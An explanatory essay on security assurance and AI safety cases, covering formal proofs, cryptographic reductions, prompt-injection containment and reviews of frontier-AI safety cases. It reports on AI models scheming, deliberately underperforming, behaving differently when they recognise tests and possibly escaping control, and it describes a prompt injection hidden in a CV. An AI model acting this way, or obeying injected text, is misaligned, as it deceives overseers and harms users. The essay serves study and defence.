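Random tests would almost certainly have missed the padding size that crashed the web server in GitHub's example. Someone trying to prove that the server never divides by zero would have to ask which padding sizes make the divisor zero, and could find the answer with simple algebra.

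For a program that runs indefinitely, a proof can go like this:

1. State a property that should always hold, such as "no program can read another program's memory without permission".
2. Show that it holds when the system starts.
3. For each operation the system can perform, show that if the property holds beforehand, it also holds afterwards, whatever the input.
4. Conclude that it holds after any sequence of operations.

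An attacker can choose the inputs and their order, but every choice is one of the sequences in step 4.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. Böhme (2024) describes its history in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code, and its developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof. By 2013 they had proved that it enforces a stated policy on which data each program may read or change, even if the program is malicious and has not been written yet.

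The proof was about a mathematical model of the kernel, and the model left out how long things take. About four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that exploits how modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and starting on them early. If secret data affects this early work, it also slightly affects how long later steps take, and a program that measures those times can work out the secret. The proof contained no mistake, but the developers had assumed that the hardware behaves as their model describes, and keeping data secret turned out to require a property that the model couldn't express.

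Adding that property is hard because different leaks need different rules. Blocking Spectre takes a rule about instructions the processor runs early, and blocking Meltdown, a related attack, takes another about the processor's short-term memory. Future processors may leak in other ways. The developers would then be listing leaks, which is the kind of work the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

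In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot explain why this problem is general. A proof gives certainty about a model, but only observation can show how well the model fits the world. Newton's formula for falling objects ignores air resistance, which is fine for a brick but wrong for a feather, and the two cases can't be told apart from the formula alone.

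Even so, the seL4 proof was worth having. Spectre also affected kernels without proofs, and those kernels had ordinary bugs of the kinds seL4's developers had ruled out. Böhme still counts seL4 among the most secure systems ever built.

### Covering attacks that nobody has invented

Cryptographers usually can't prove that no attacker will ever succeed, because someone with unlimited time could try every key. Instead, they assume that the attacker has limited resources but can use any method. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2012) gives a typical claim, that an attacker limited to 2^100 operations and 2^50 blocks of messages has at most a 2^−20 chance (about one in a million) of breaking a particular method of detecting tampered messages.

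Such a claim usually rests on a *reduction*, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) gives a small example in which Alice sends Bob a single bit, *m*.

1. Alice and Bob share a secret string of bits, *s*, which they use only once.
2. Alice publishes Q(*s*), where Q is a public function that is easy to compute but, by assumption, too hard to reverse.
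3. She also publishes a random string, *r*, of the same length. She adds up the bits of *s* at the positions where *r* has a 1. If the sum is even, *b* is 0, and if it is odd, *b* is 1.
4. She sends *m* unchanged if *b* is 0, and flips it if *b* is 1. Bob knows *s*, so he can work out *b* and recover *m*.

Suppose an attacker had a method that always worked out *b* from Q(*s*) and *r*. Running it with *r* set to 1000... would give us the first bit of *s*, running it with 0100... would give us the second, and so on. If *s* had 256 bits, 256 runs would give us all of it. This would reverse Q, which we assumed nobody can do, so no practical method of this kind exists.

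The argument also applies to a less reliable attacker. If the method is right for 90% of random strings, we can run it on a random *r*, then on *r* with its first bit flipped. If both answers are right, they differ exactly when the first bit of *s* is 1. Both are right at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over many random strings almost certainly gives us that bit. The Goldreich–Levin theorem extends this to any attacker who does noticeably better than guessing.

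The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker's method works, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. As Zhang points out, standard definitions of security already include attackers that use AI. But AI might change whether the underlying problem, here reversing Q, is really hard.

A reduction covers only the attackers in its definition. Alice's scheme gives no protection against someone who reads *s* off her laptop. Cryptographers think highly of SHA-3, a standard for scrambling data, but Böhme describes a programming error in its most widely used implementation that let attackers run their own code on a victim's machine. Cryptographers have also published incorrect proofs and chosen bad definitions. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* argues that several leading schemes are far less secure under the usual definitions than people believe, because those definitions count attack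 programs that exist in principle but that nobody could find.

### AI and the hard problems behind encryption

RSA, which dates from the 1970s, is one of the most studied systems in cryptography. Its public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind and outside cryptographers published two results on RSA with 1,024-bit keys, an old and fairly short size. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents found ways to forge signatures and factor keys with less computing, and that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, explains that the agents cut the computing needed for a known forgery method by a factor of 3.5, mainly through better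 code and organisation, and tested the method on a simulated signing service. The factoring method could cut the computing needed to break each additional key by a factor of about 30 after some shared preparation, but that figure comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has implemented the method yet.

The forgery relied on a service that signs data chosen by the attacker, not on factoring the key, which would have taken more than a thousand times as much computing. So even if factoring were as hard as hoped, the security of RSA signatures would still depend on how people use them.

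These results did little immediate damage, partly because NIST had stopped allowing new signatures with 1,024-bit keys long before. Cryptographers knew which assumption those keys depended on, could see it weakening as computers improved, and moved to longer keys.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. A reader commenting under *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) put the cost of finding it at about $100,000.

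On November 30, Anthropic released papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the main standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that one paper gives a faster quantum method for some of the underlying problems, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in *structured* lattices, on which both standards rely, while three other papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Days later, the US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to quantum-resistant cryptography, and Google and Mozilla said they would stop using P-256, a widespread older method. Mowshowitz says unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the official warnings.

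If many products rely on one assumption and it fails, they all become vulnerable at once, like barriers that share a common cause of failure. But thousands of experts can study one mathematical problem, and their results can raise confidence as well as lower it. A list of known attacks can't raise confidence in the same way, because nobody can tell from its length whether it is nearly complete.

### Assuming that an attack succeeds

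When engineers can neither list the safe inputs nor prove anything useful about the rest, they can assume that an attack will work and limit what it can reach. Firefox's developers do this by running each website in a sandbox. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this approach for prompt injection.

David C's NCSC article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack called SQL injection. Many websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type part of a command and make the database run it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. This works whatever the visitor types, so developers don't need a list of dangerous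 phrases.

Language models have no such separation. The developer's instructions and the outside text reach the model as one stream, and the model predicts what comes next. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to assess a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve them for interview. Developers can make the attack harder by marking the CV as data or training the model to give it less weight. But David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. He also warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

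His advice leads to a different kind of analysis, which we can apply to an assistant that reads email:

1. Assume that a stranger's email can take complete control of the model.
2. List the tools and data that the model can use while it reads that email.
3. Work out the worst thing the stranger could do with them.
4. Remove tools, using ordinary code that the model can't override, until the worst case is tolerable. If that leaves the assistant useless, don't use a language model for this job.

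This still involves listing the assistant's tools, but its developer chose them and can count them. Suppose the assistant can read the whole mailbox and send messages. The stranger could then have it forward every private email. If the surrounding program lets it see only the stranger's email and write a summary, the worst result is probably a misleading summary.

David C quotes a simple version of the rule from a social media discussion, which says that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email, for example, shouldn't be able to do anything the stranger couldn't do directly. This can make the assistant less useful. The Record, a news outlet that covered the article, notes that one proposed solution would, by its author's own admission, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

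The method assumes the developer has found every way out of the box, and some are easy to miss. If the summary can include an image from the web, the image's address might carry private data to whoever runs the site hosting it. The user can also be a way out if they believe a false summary and send the money themselves.

A developer who follows this advice can admit that nobody knows every prompt injection and still make a good case that none of them will empty the user's bank account. The history of SQL injection suggests that many developers won't follow it. David C says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already central to many websites, and that defaults improved only after a decade of break-ins. He fears the same will happen with prompt injection.

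### How the assumptions fail

Böhme argues that we must assume exploitable flaws exist in any sufficiently large piece of software, whatever method its developers used. As evidence, he cites systems that failed despite credible assurances.

Some systems failed because nobody had thought of a property they needed. In 2018, Google gave Android phones a tool for cropping images. Five years later, researchers found that the tool kept the part the user had cut off, so a person who cropped a card number out of a photo might still have shared it. Until then, apparently, nobody had written down that cropping should delete that part.

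Others failed because a stated assumption was false. Bognar and colleagues studied two designs for protected areas inside small processors, both with security proofs. They identified nine assumptions, including that a certain signal carries a complete memory address and that all components use the same key size, and found a way to exploit each one.

The tools engineers rely on can fail too. Ken Thompson showed in a lecture how someone could alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it inserts a hidden flaw into other programs and into every later version of itself. The source code of all these programs would look clean. Engineers who check the compiler with another tool then have to trust that tool.

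A system may also seem secure because nobody has had a reason to attack it. For several years, hackers broke the restrictions on each new iPhone within weeks of its release, because there was a large market for doing so. A less popular phone with the same flaws could have gone years without a known break-in.

These cases support the conclusion that a proof never makes a real system certain to be safe. Böhme chose them because they were failures, so they can't show how often security guarantees hold. They also don't show that a typical system with a proof is likely to cause harm, and Böhme doesn't claim this. His remedy is to attack a system after proving it secure, correct whichever property or assumption was at fault, prove the system secure again and repeat. This resembles patching, but each correction should apply to the most general form of the attack, so it can also block attacks that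 nobody has tried.

That procedure is reasonable if people survive the failures and learn about them, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect with superintelligence.

### Carrying the methods over to AI models

Default deny works well for an AI system with a narrow job. If a model controls the heating in an office, a few lines of ordinary code can reject any setting outside 15 to 25 degrees, regardless of why the model chose it. A general assistant is much harder to restrict this way. Nobody can list all the safe answers to questions that users haven't asked yet, and an assistant that could give only pre-approved answers would lose most of its value.

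A list of permitted programs also gives less protection when one of them is an AI agent. Ranum's list worked because each of his 30 programs did a limited number of things. Permitting an agent that can write and run new programs also permits those programs, unless something else restricts them.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular AI is safe. It shows only that no algorithm can decide for *every* program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. seL4's developers needed a proof for just one program, and they could design that program with the proof in mind. A language model is harder to prove safe because developers train it instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and the result is billions of numbers without a readable specification.

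Even someone who could prove things about those numbers would need to know what to prove. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) explains that code-breaking suits AI well because the security models are mathematically complete and a computer can check immediately whether a key decrypts a message. Nobody can check in the same way whether an answer about chemistry is harmful, because that depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they will do next. A developer could prove that a model never produces certain sentences, but that would be enumerating badness again. Böhme mentions the related problem that a formal definition of a word like "fairness" may not match what people mean by it.

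Optimists can answer that a safety argument can focus on limits that are easy to define, such as which files an agent can open, which computers it can contact and how much money it can spend, without defining all harm. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so engineers can prove that the software works without proving anything about the model. If the proofs and their assumptions hold, an agent with a budget of $100 can't spend $101, even if a stranger has taken control of it or training has given it bad goals. AI systems can now prove major theorems, so proofs as long as seL4's should also become much easier to produce.

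Sceptics can accept all of this and still worry about what the limits let through. People use an AI system because they want to act on its output, and limits that let out useful designs and advice can let out harmful ones too. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help people choose the right property to prove. A very capable AI that wanted to escape would also search for a false assumption in the proof, as the people who found Spectre did, and it might know more about the hardware than anyone who wrote the proof. Companies will be tempted to loosen the limits, since an agent with more access is worth more to customers.

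The optimists have the better argument about present systems with limited tasks. Developers can make some serious harms very unlikely in these systems without listing any attacks, so a critic who only points out that the list is incomplete hasn't found a flaw. A proper objection would have to name an assumption that might be false, such as the assumption that the agent has no other way to reach the internet.

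For a superintelligence with broad access, the sceptics are more convincing. Its limits would have to withstand a system that is better than their designers at finding mistakes, and many of the harms would come through channels that people had left open on purpose. That is good reason to say that nobody has shown such a system to be safe. How likely it is to cause harm still depends on what it would try to do.

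## How safety cases handle the risk that remains

Somebody has to decide whether to use a system even when nobody can prove that it is safe or list every way it could cause harm. In many dangerous industries, that decision depends on a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings now use safety cases too.

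### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement such as "this valve will close in an emergency". The evidence might be a test result or a maintenance record, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft the letters that patients take home, and a doctor will check and sign each one. The hospital's main claim is that at most one signed letter in 1,000 will contain a serious medication error. It supports this with three smaller claims.

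| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The known hazards are under control | Ordinary code compares every drug and dose with the prescription record and blocks any mismatch | Tests of the code |
| The search for hazards was adequate | Two teams worked separately and found mostly the same hazards | Both teams' lists, and three years of incident reports |
| Errors from any cause are rare enough | A trial would have revealed them, whatever caused them | 3,000 signed letters, which a second doctor checked without finding a serious error |

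The first claim isn't enough, because the hospital has no specific control for a hazard that nobody listed. The case covers unlisted hazards through its second claim, that the search was adequate. A search is adequate if whatever the teams missed is too rare or too mild to push the total risk over the limit, so it doesn't have to be complete.

The third claim gives some protection if the second is wrong. By the 3/n rule, a trial of 3,000 letters without a serious error shows with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000, including errors from hazards on neither list. That holds only if the trial resembled normal use. Without the trial, a reviewer who named one serious hazard that both teams had missed could invalidate the whole case.

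### Accepting what is left

Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they try to make it less likely or less harmful. Residual risk here means all the risk that remains, not just the chance that the next software test finds a new bug. For example, a nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radioactive leak. A named risk owner, sometimes called the duty holder, decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

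The owner can accept only so much risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

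Between those two nuclear limits, the owner must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people, and will run for another 40 years. The expected number of deaths over that time is 0.04. A backup pump that halves this number is worth £40,000 if we value preventing a death at £2 million. If the pump costs £100,000, its cost exceeds the benefit, but arguably not grossly, so the owner should probably buy it. The owner could refuse a pump that costs £10 million.

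Feakins and colleagues point out that human extinction is hard to assess this way because, if it counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it seems to make the risk infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, but no safety measure could cost grossly more than an infinite benefit. Counting only the eight billion or so people alive today gives a finite answer. If each life is valued at £2 million, removing a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be worth £16 billion. ALARP could therefore require an AI developer to spend a lot on safety even if everyone agreed that extinction was very unlikely.

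### From defeaters to recorded doubts

Suppose a reviewer points out that the hospital's trial lasted only a month, and that doctors who have seen good drafts for half a year may stop reading them closely. This objection is a defeater because it gives a reason to doubt that the trial resembled normal use.

The hospital could answer with records from another hospital where doctors kept catching errors for years. It could also change the system, perhaps by planting an obvious mistake in an occasional draft to check that the doctor notices. The hospital records any doubt that remains as a residual doubt. Somebody estimates how much risk the doubt adds and explains this to the people affected, and the risk owner decides whether to accept that risk. Many organisations keep a hazard log, which tracks each hazard and the work still to do on it.

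"You may have missed something" is also a defeater, and nobody can fully refute it. If one unanswered doubt were enough to reject a safety case, no bridge or hospital could be approved, because this doubt applies to all of them. It is better to record it as a residual doubt and estimate its size. The hospital could estimate this from the results of its trial, the overlap between its two teams' lists, or the share of past incidents that earlier teams had foreseen. A more specific objection, such as "nobody checked what happens when two patients have the same name", needs a specific answer.

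A safety case can easily leave out an estimate of how much risk remains. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Its developer can't remove everything relevant from the training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds another kind of safety training. The risk owner may then accept that, as a side effect, training on human feedback can make a model flatter its users. The example sets out the steps clearly but doesn't estimate how often the model would still help with a weapon, which is what the owner most needs to know.

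### Who has to prove what

The developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, so a regulator can refuse approval because the evidence is too weak, without showing that the system is dangerous.

Suppose the hospital's limit were one serious error in 10,000 letters instead of one in 1,000. A trial of 3,000 letters couldn't show that the model meets that limit, because the 3/n rule would require 30,000. The regulator should then refuse approval, even if the true error rate might be zero and everyone involved thinks the model is probably fine. Similarly, a developer that can't defend its search for hazards may fail to get approval, but that doesn't mean harm is likely.

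Putting the burden of proof on the developer can delay a useful model. If the model would have prevented more errors than it caused, patients suffer more errors while the hospital collects evidence. Delay is easier to justify for a reactor than for a spelling checker, because mistakenly approving a reactor could kill many people. It also makes sense to ask the developer for the evidence because the developer knows the system best and profits from approval.

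### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The case was for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its argument went roughly like this:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model must be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans, and must also understand its own situation.
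2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

This argument doesn't require a list of routes. If step 1 is true, every route to severe harm by scheming requires both abilities, so a model that lacks either one can't take any of those routes.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested that reasoning. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, because a developer reviewing its own work tends to look for confirmation.

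They challenged step 1 by looking for severe harm that had needed no special stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update through a privileged channel, and ordinary checks failed to stop it. The update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This is a good counterexample to a claim DeepMind made in support of step 1, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

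The reviewers' other main example is weaker. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. DeepMind's paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had supplied their own definition, with a financial threshold of $1 billion, which the Knight Capital loss doesn't meet. Both cases were also accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to find a suitable channel and make a harmful change that looked innocent. That may take some stealth, though perhaps much less than DeepMind assumed.

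The evidence for step 2 came from tests. Barrett and colleagues judged that these moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. Nobody had ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. Developers also want to improve some of the relevant abilities because they make a model more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

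The reviewers' most important finding concerned doubts that DeepMind had raised about its own safety case. DeepMind listed several defeaters and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. It didn't estimate how much risk they added or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers concluded that nobody can accept the residual risk of such a case. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its doubts, but a risk owner would still not know how much they mattered.

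The review shows that the case didn't justify deployment, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was likely to cause harm. Its judgment of the case may be a little harsh on DeepMind. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they applied the stricter standard for deployment. They also say that the case's gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

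### How developers look for hazards

Feakins and colleagues think that most proposed safety cases for advanced AI take the name from older industries but not enough of the method. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it doesn't crash in tests. Testing alone couldn't show that an aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion limit, because one aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 340,000 years without a catastrophic failure.

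AI safety cases, by contrast, tend to focus on tests shortly before release. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start by identifying hazards, to record how choices about training data and methods reduced them, and to continue this work until the system is retired.

Their own illustration has a gap, though. Its main claim is that an AI system won't lead to a catastrophe, but the argument covers only two hazards, weapons and a model that deceives its developers. This is forgivable because they present it as a basic example, but a real case with that structure would need another argument that no other hazard matters.

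One way to support such an argument is to search for hazards systematically. In their safety frameworks, AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but not a systematic method. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a system from a published sketch of a safety case. The method has four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
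2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system.
3. For each instruction, ask whether harm could follow if somebody fails to give it, gives it when they shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could cause each of these failures.

An order to shut down a model could come too late because, for example, the security team lacks the authority to overrule managers who want the work finished. In the third stage of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts ask about such an order even though no component has broken. Mylius found human, organisational and technical causes of harm that an unstructured search might miss, and suggests using STPA to check the coverage of existing safety cases.

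The evidence supports only "might miss", because Mylius didn't have a second team search the same system without STPA, and the sketch wasn't meant to be a complete list. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Trained teams' hazard lists can differ a lot, so even a systematic search is better evidence when two teams have done it.

Companies have promised very little about searching for unknown hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers in December 2025. Each framework was scored from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, and 50% that it covers it moderately well with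 important gaps. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores.

Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. For commitments to identify previously unknown risks, nine of the twelve developers scored 0% and the other three at most 10%. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teams might come across new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". Meta and Cohere each scored 50% on a separate criterion about looking for new kinds of risk after release.

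These scores measure public promises, and a company may search harder than it promises. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the assessment gave no credit for work outside the frameworks. The assessment also predates the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. But in an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and said its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. Companies can therefore make such a promise, and it is fair to criticize the later version for omitting it.

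Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on this assessment, the DeepMind review, and the paper by Ziosi and colleagues. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected teams would be.

### Current practice

In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. They are a step towards safety cases, and the company was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out precautions for three stages. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes. Once staff use the models, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and when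 it releases them, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment.

OpenAI also has something close to a risk owner. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leaders approve or reject the internal safety group's advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI may deploy a model with "High" capability once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve developers below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check.

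Anthropic reports its safety tests in documents called system cards. The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes an update on alignment risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls this update a "delta", meaning a set of changes to an earlier assessment. Updating saves work, but a hazard missing from the earlier assessment could easily be missing from the update too.

### Models that recognise tests

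Test results support a safety case only if the model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely more on catching misbehaviour in use, often by having one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring work were weakening in its pre-release tests.

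A model can recognise a test without behaving any differently. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states during an automated audit to check whether recognising tests affected its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test seemed to affect a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier model Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether this made Mythos 5.2 look safer, or by how much.

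A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% and 53%.

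The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that the model recognises could make some kinds of misbehaviour look about five times rarer than they are. A developer can estimate this effect by running the same tests with and without deliberate clues that they are tests. The estimate will be too low if the model also recognises the tests without those clues.

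### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risks, and their developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code requires developers to compare risks with acceptance criteria and to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Developers must also explain why they are going ahead. If the risk is still unacceptable after they add safeguards, they must add more, stop the deployment or withdraw the model.

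The safety margin is a sensible response to an incomplete list, because it makes developers allow for risks they haven't found. But the code is much looser than the rules for aircraft, since developers can use verbal estimates such as "moderate", whereas the US aviation regulator sets a numerical limit for every manufacturer. Ziosi and colleagues also say developers often leave the safety margin out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses systemic risks under the EU's rules and a Californian law. It covers released models and some staff-only models that might get around oversight.

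Some developers also judge a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's framework lets it justify a deployment by comparing the added risk with competitors' models. This can be reasonable for one decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as risky as the model that preceded all ten. An absolute limit would reveal that increase, while a comparison with the latest competitor might not.

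### When ignorance looks like assurance

Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create "a false sense of safety". A long document full of numbered claims can look thorough even if its writers never considered the most important hazard. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, worries that safety cases distort how developers think, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence.

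Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's life. That answers Greenblatt only if developers make their safety cases properly, and commercial pressure gives them reasons not to.

In the DeepMind review, the reviewers could look for a counterexample to the claim about stealth because DeepMind had written it down. If the company had announced only that it considered the risk low, outsiders would have had much more trouble finding the weak assumption. A safety case can open hazard identification to the same scrutiny if it records who searched, which methods they used, what they left out and whether they were still finding new hazards when they stopped. Readers can then judge how much the developer doesn't know.

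For this to prevent harm, somebody has to challenge the safety case before the decision. The DeepMind review appeared in April 2026, about ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI has started to bring critics in earlier. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, are working inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But if the assessors can only advise, OpenAI's leadership could still approve a safety case that the assessors found unconvincing.
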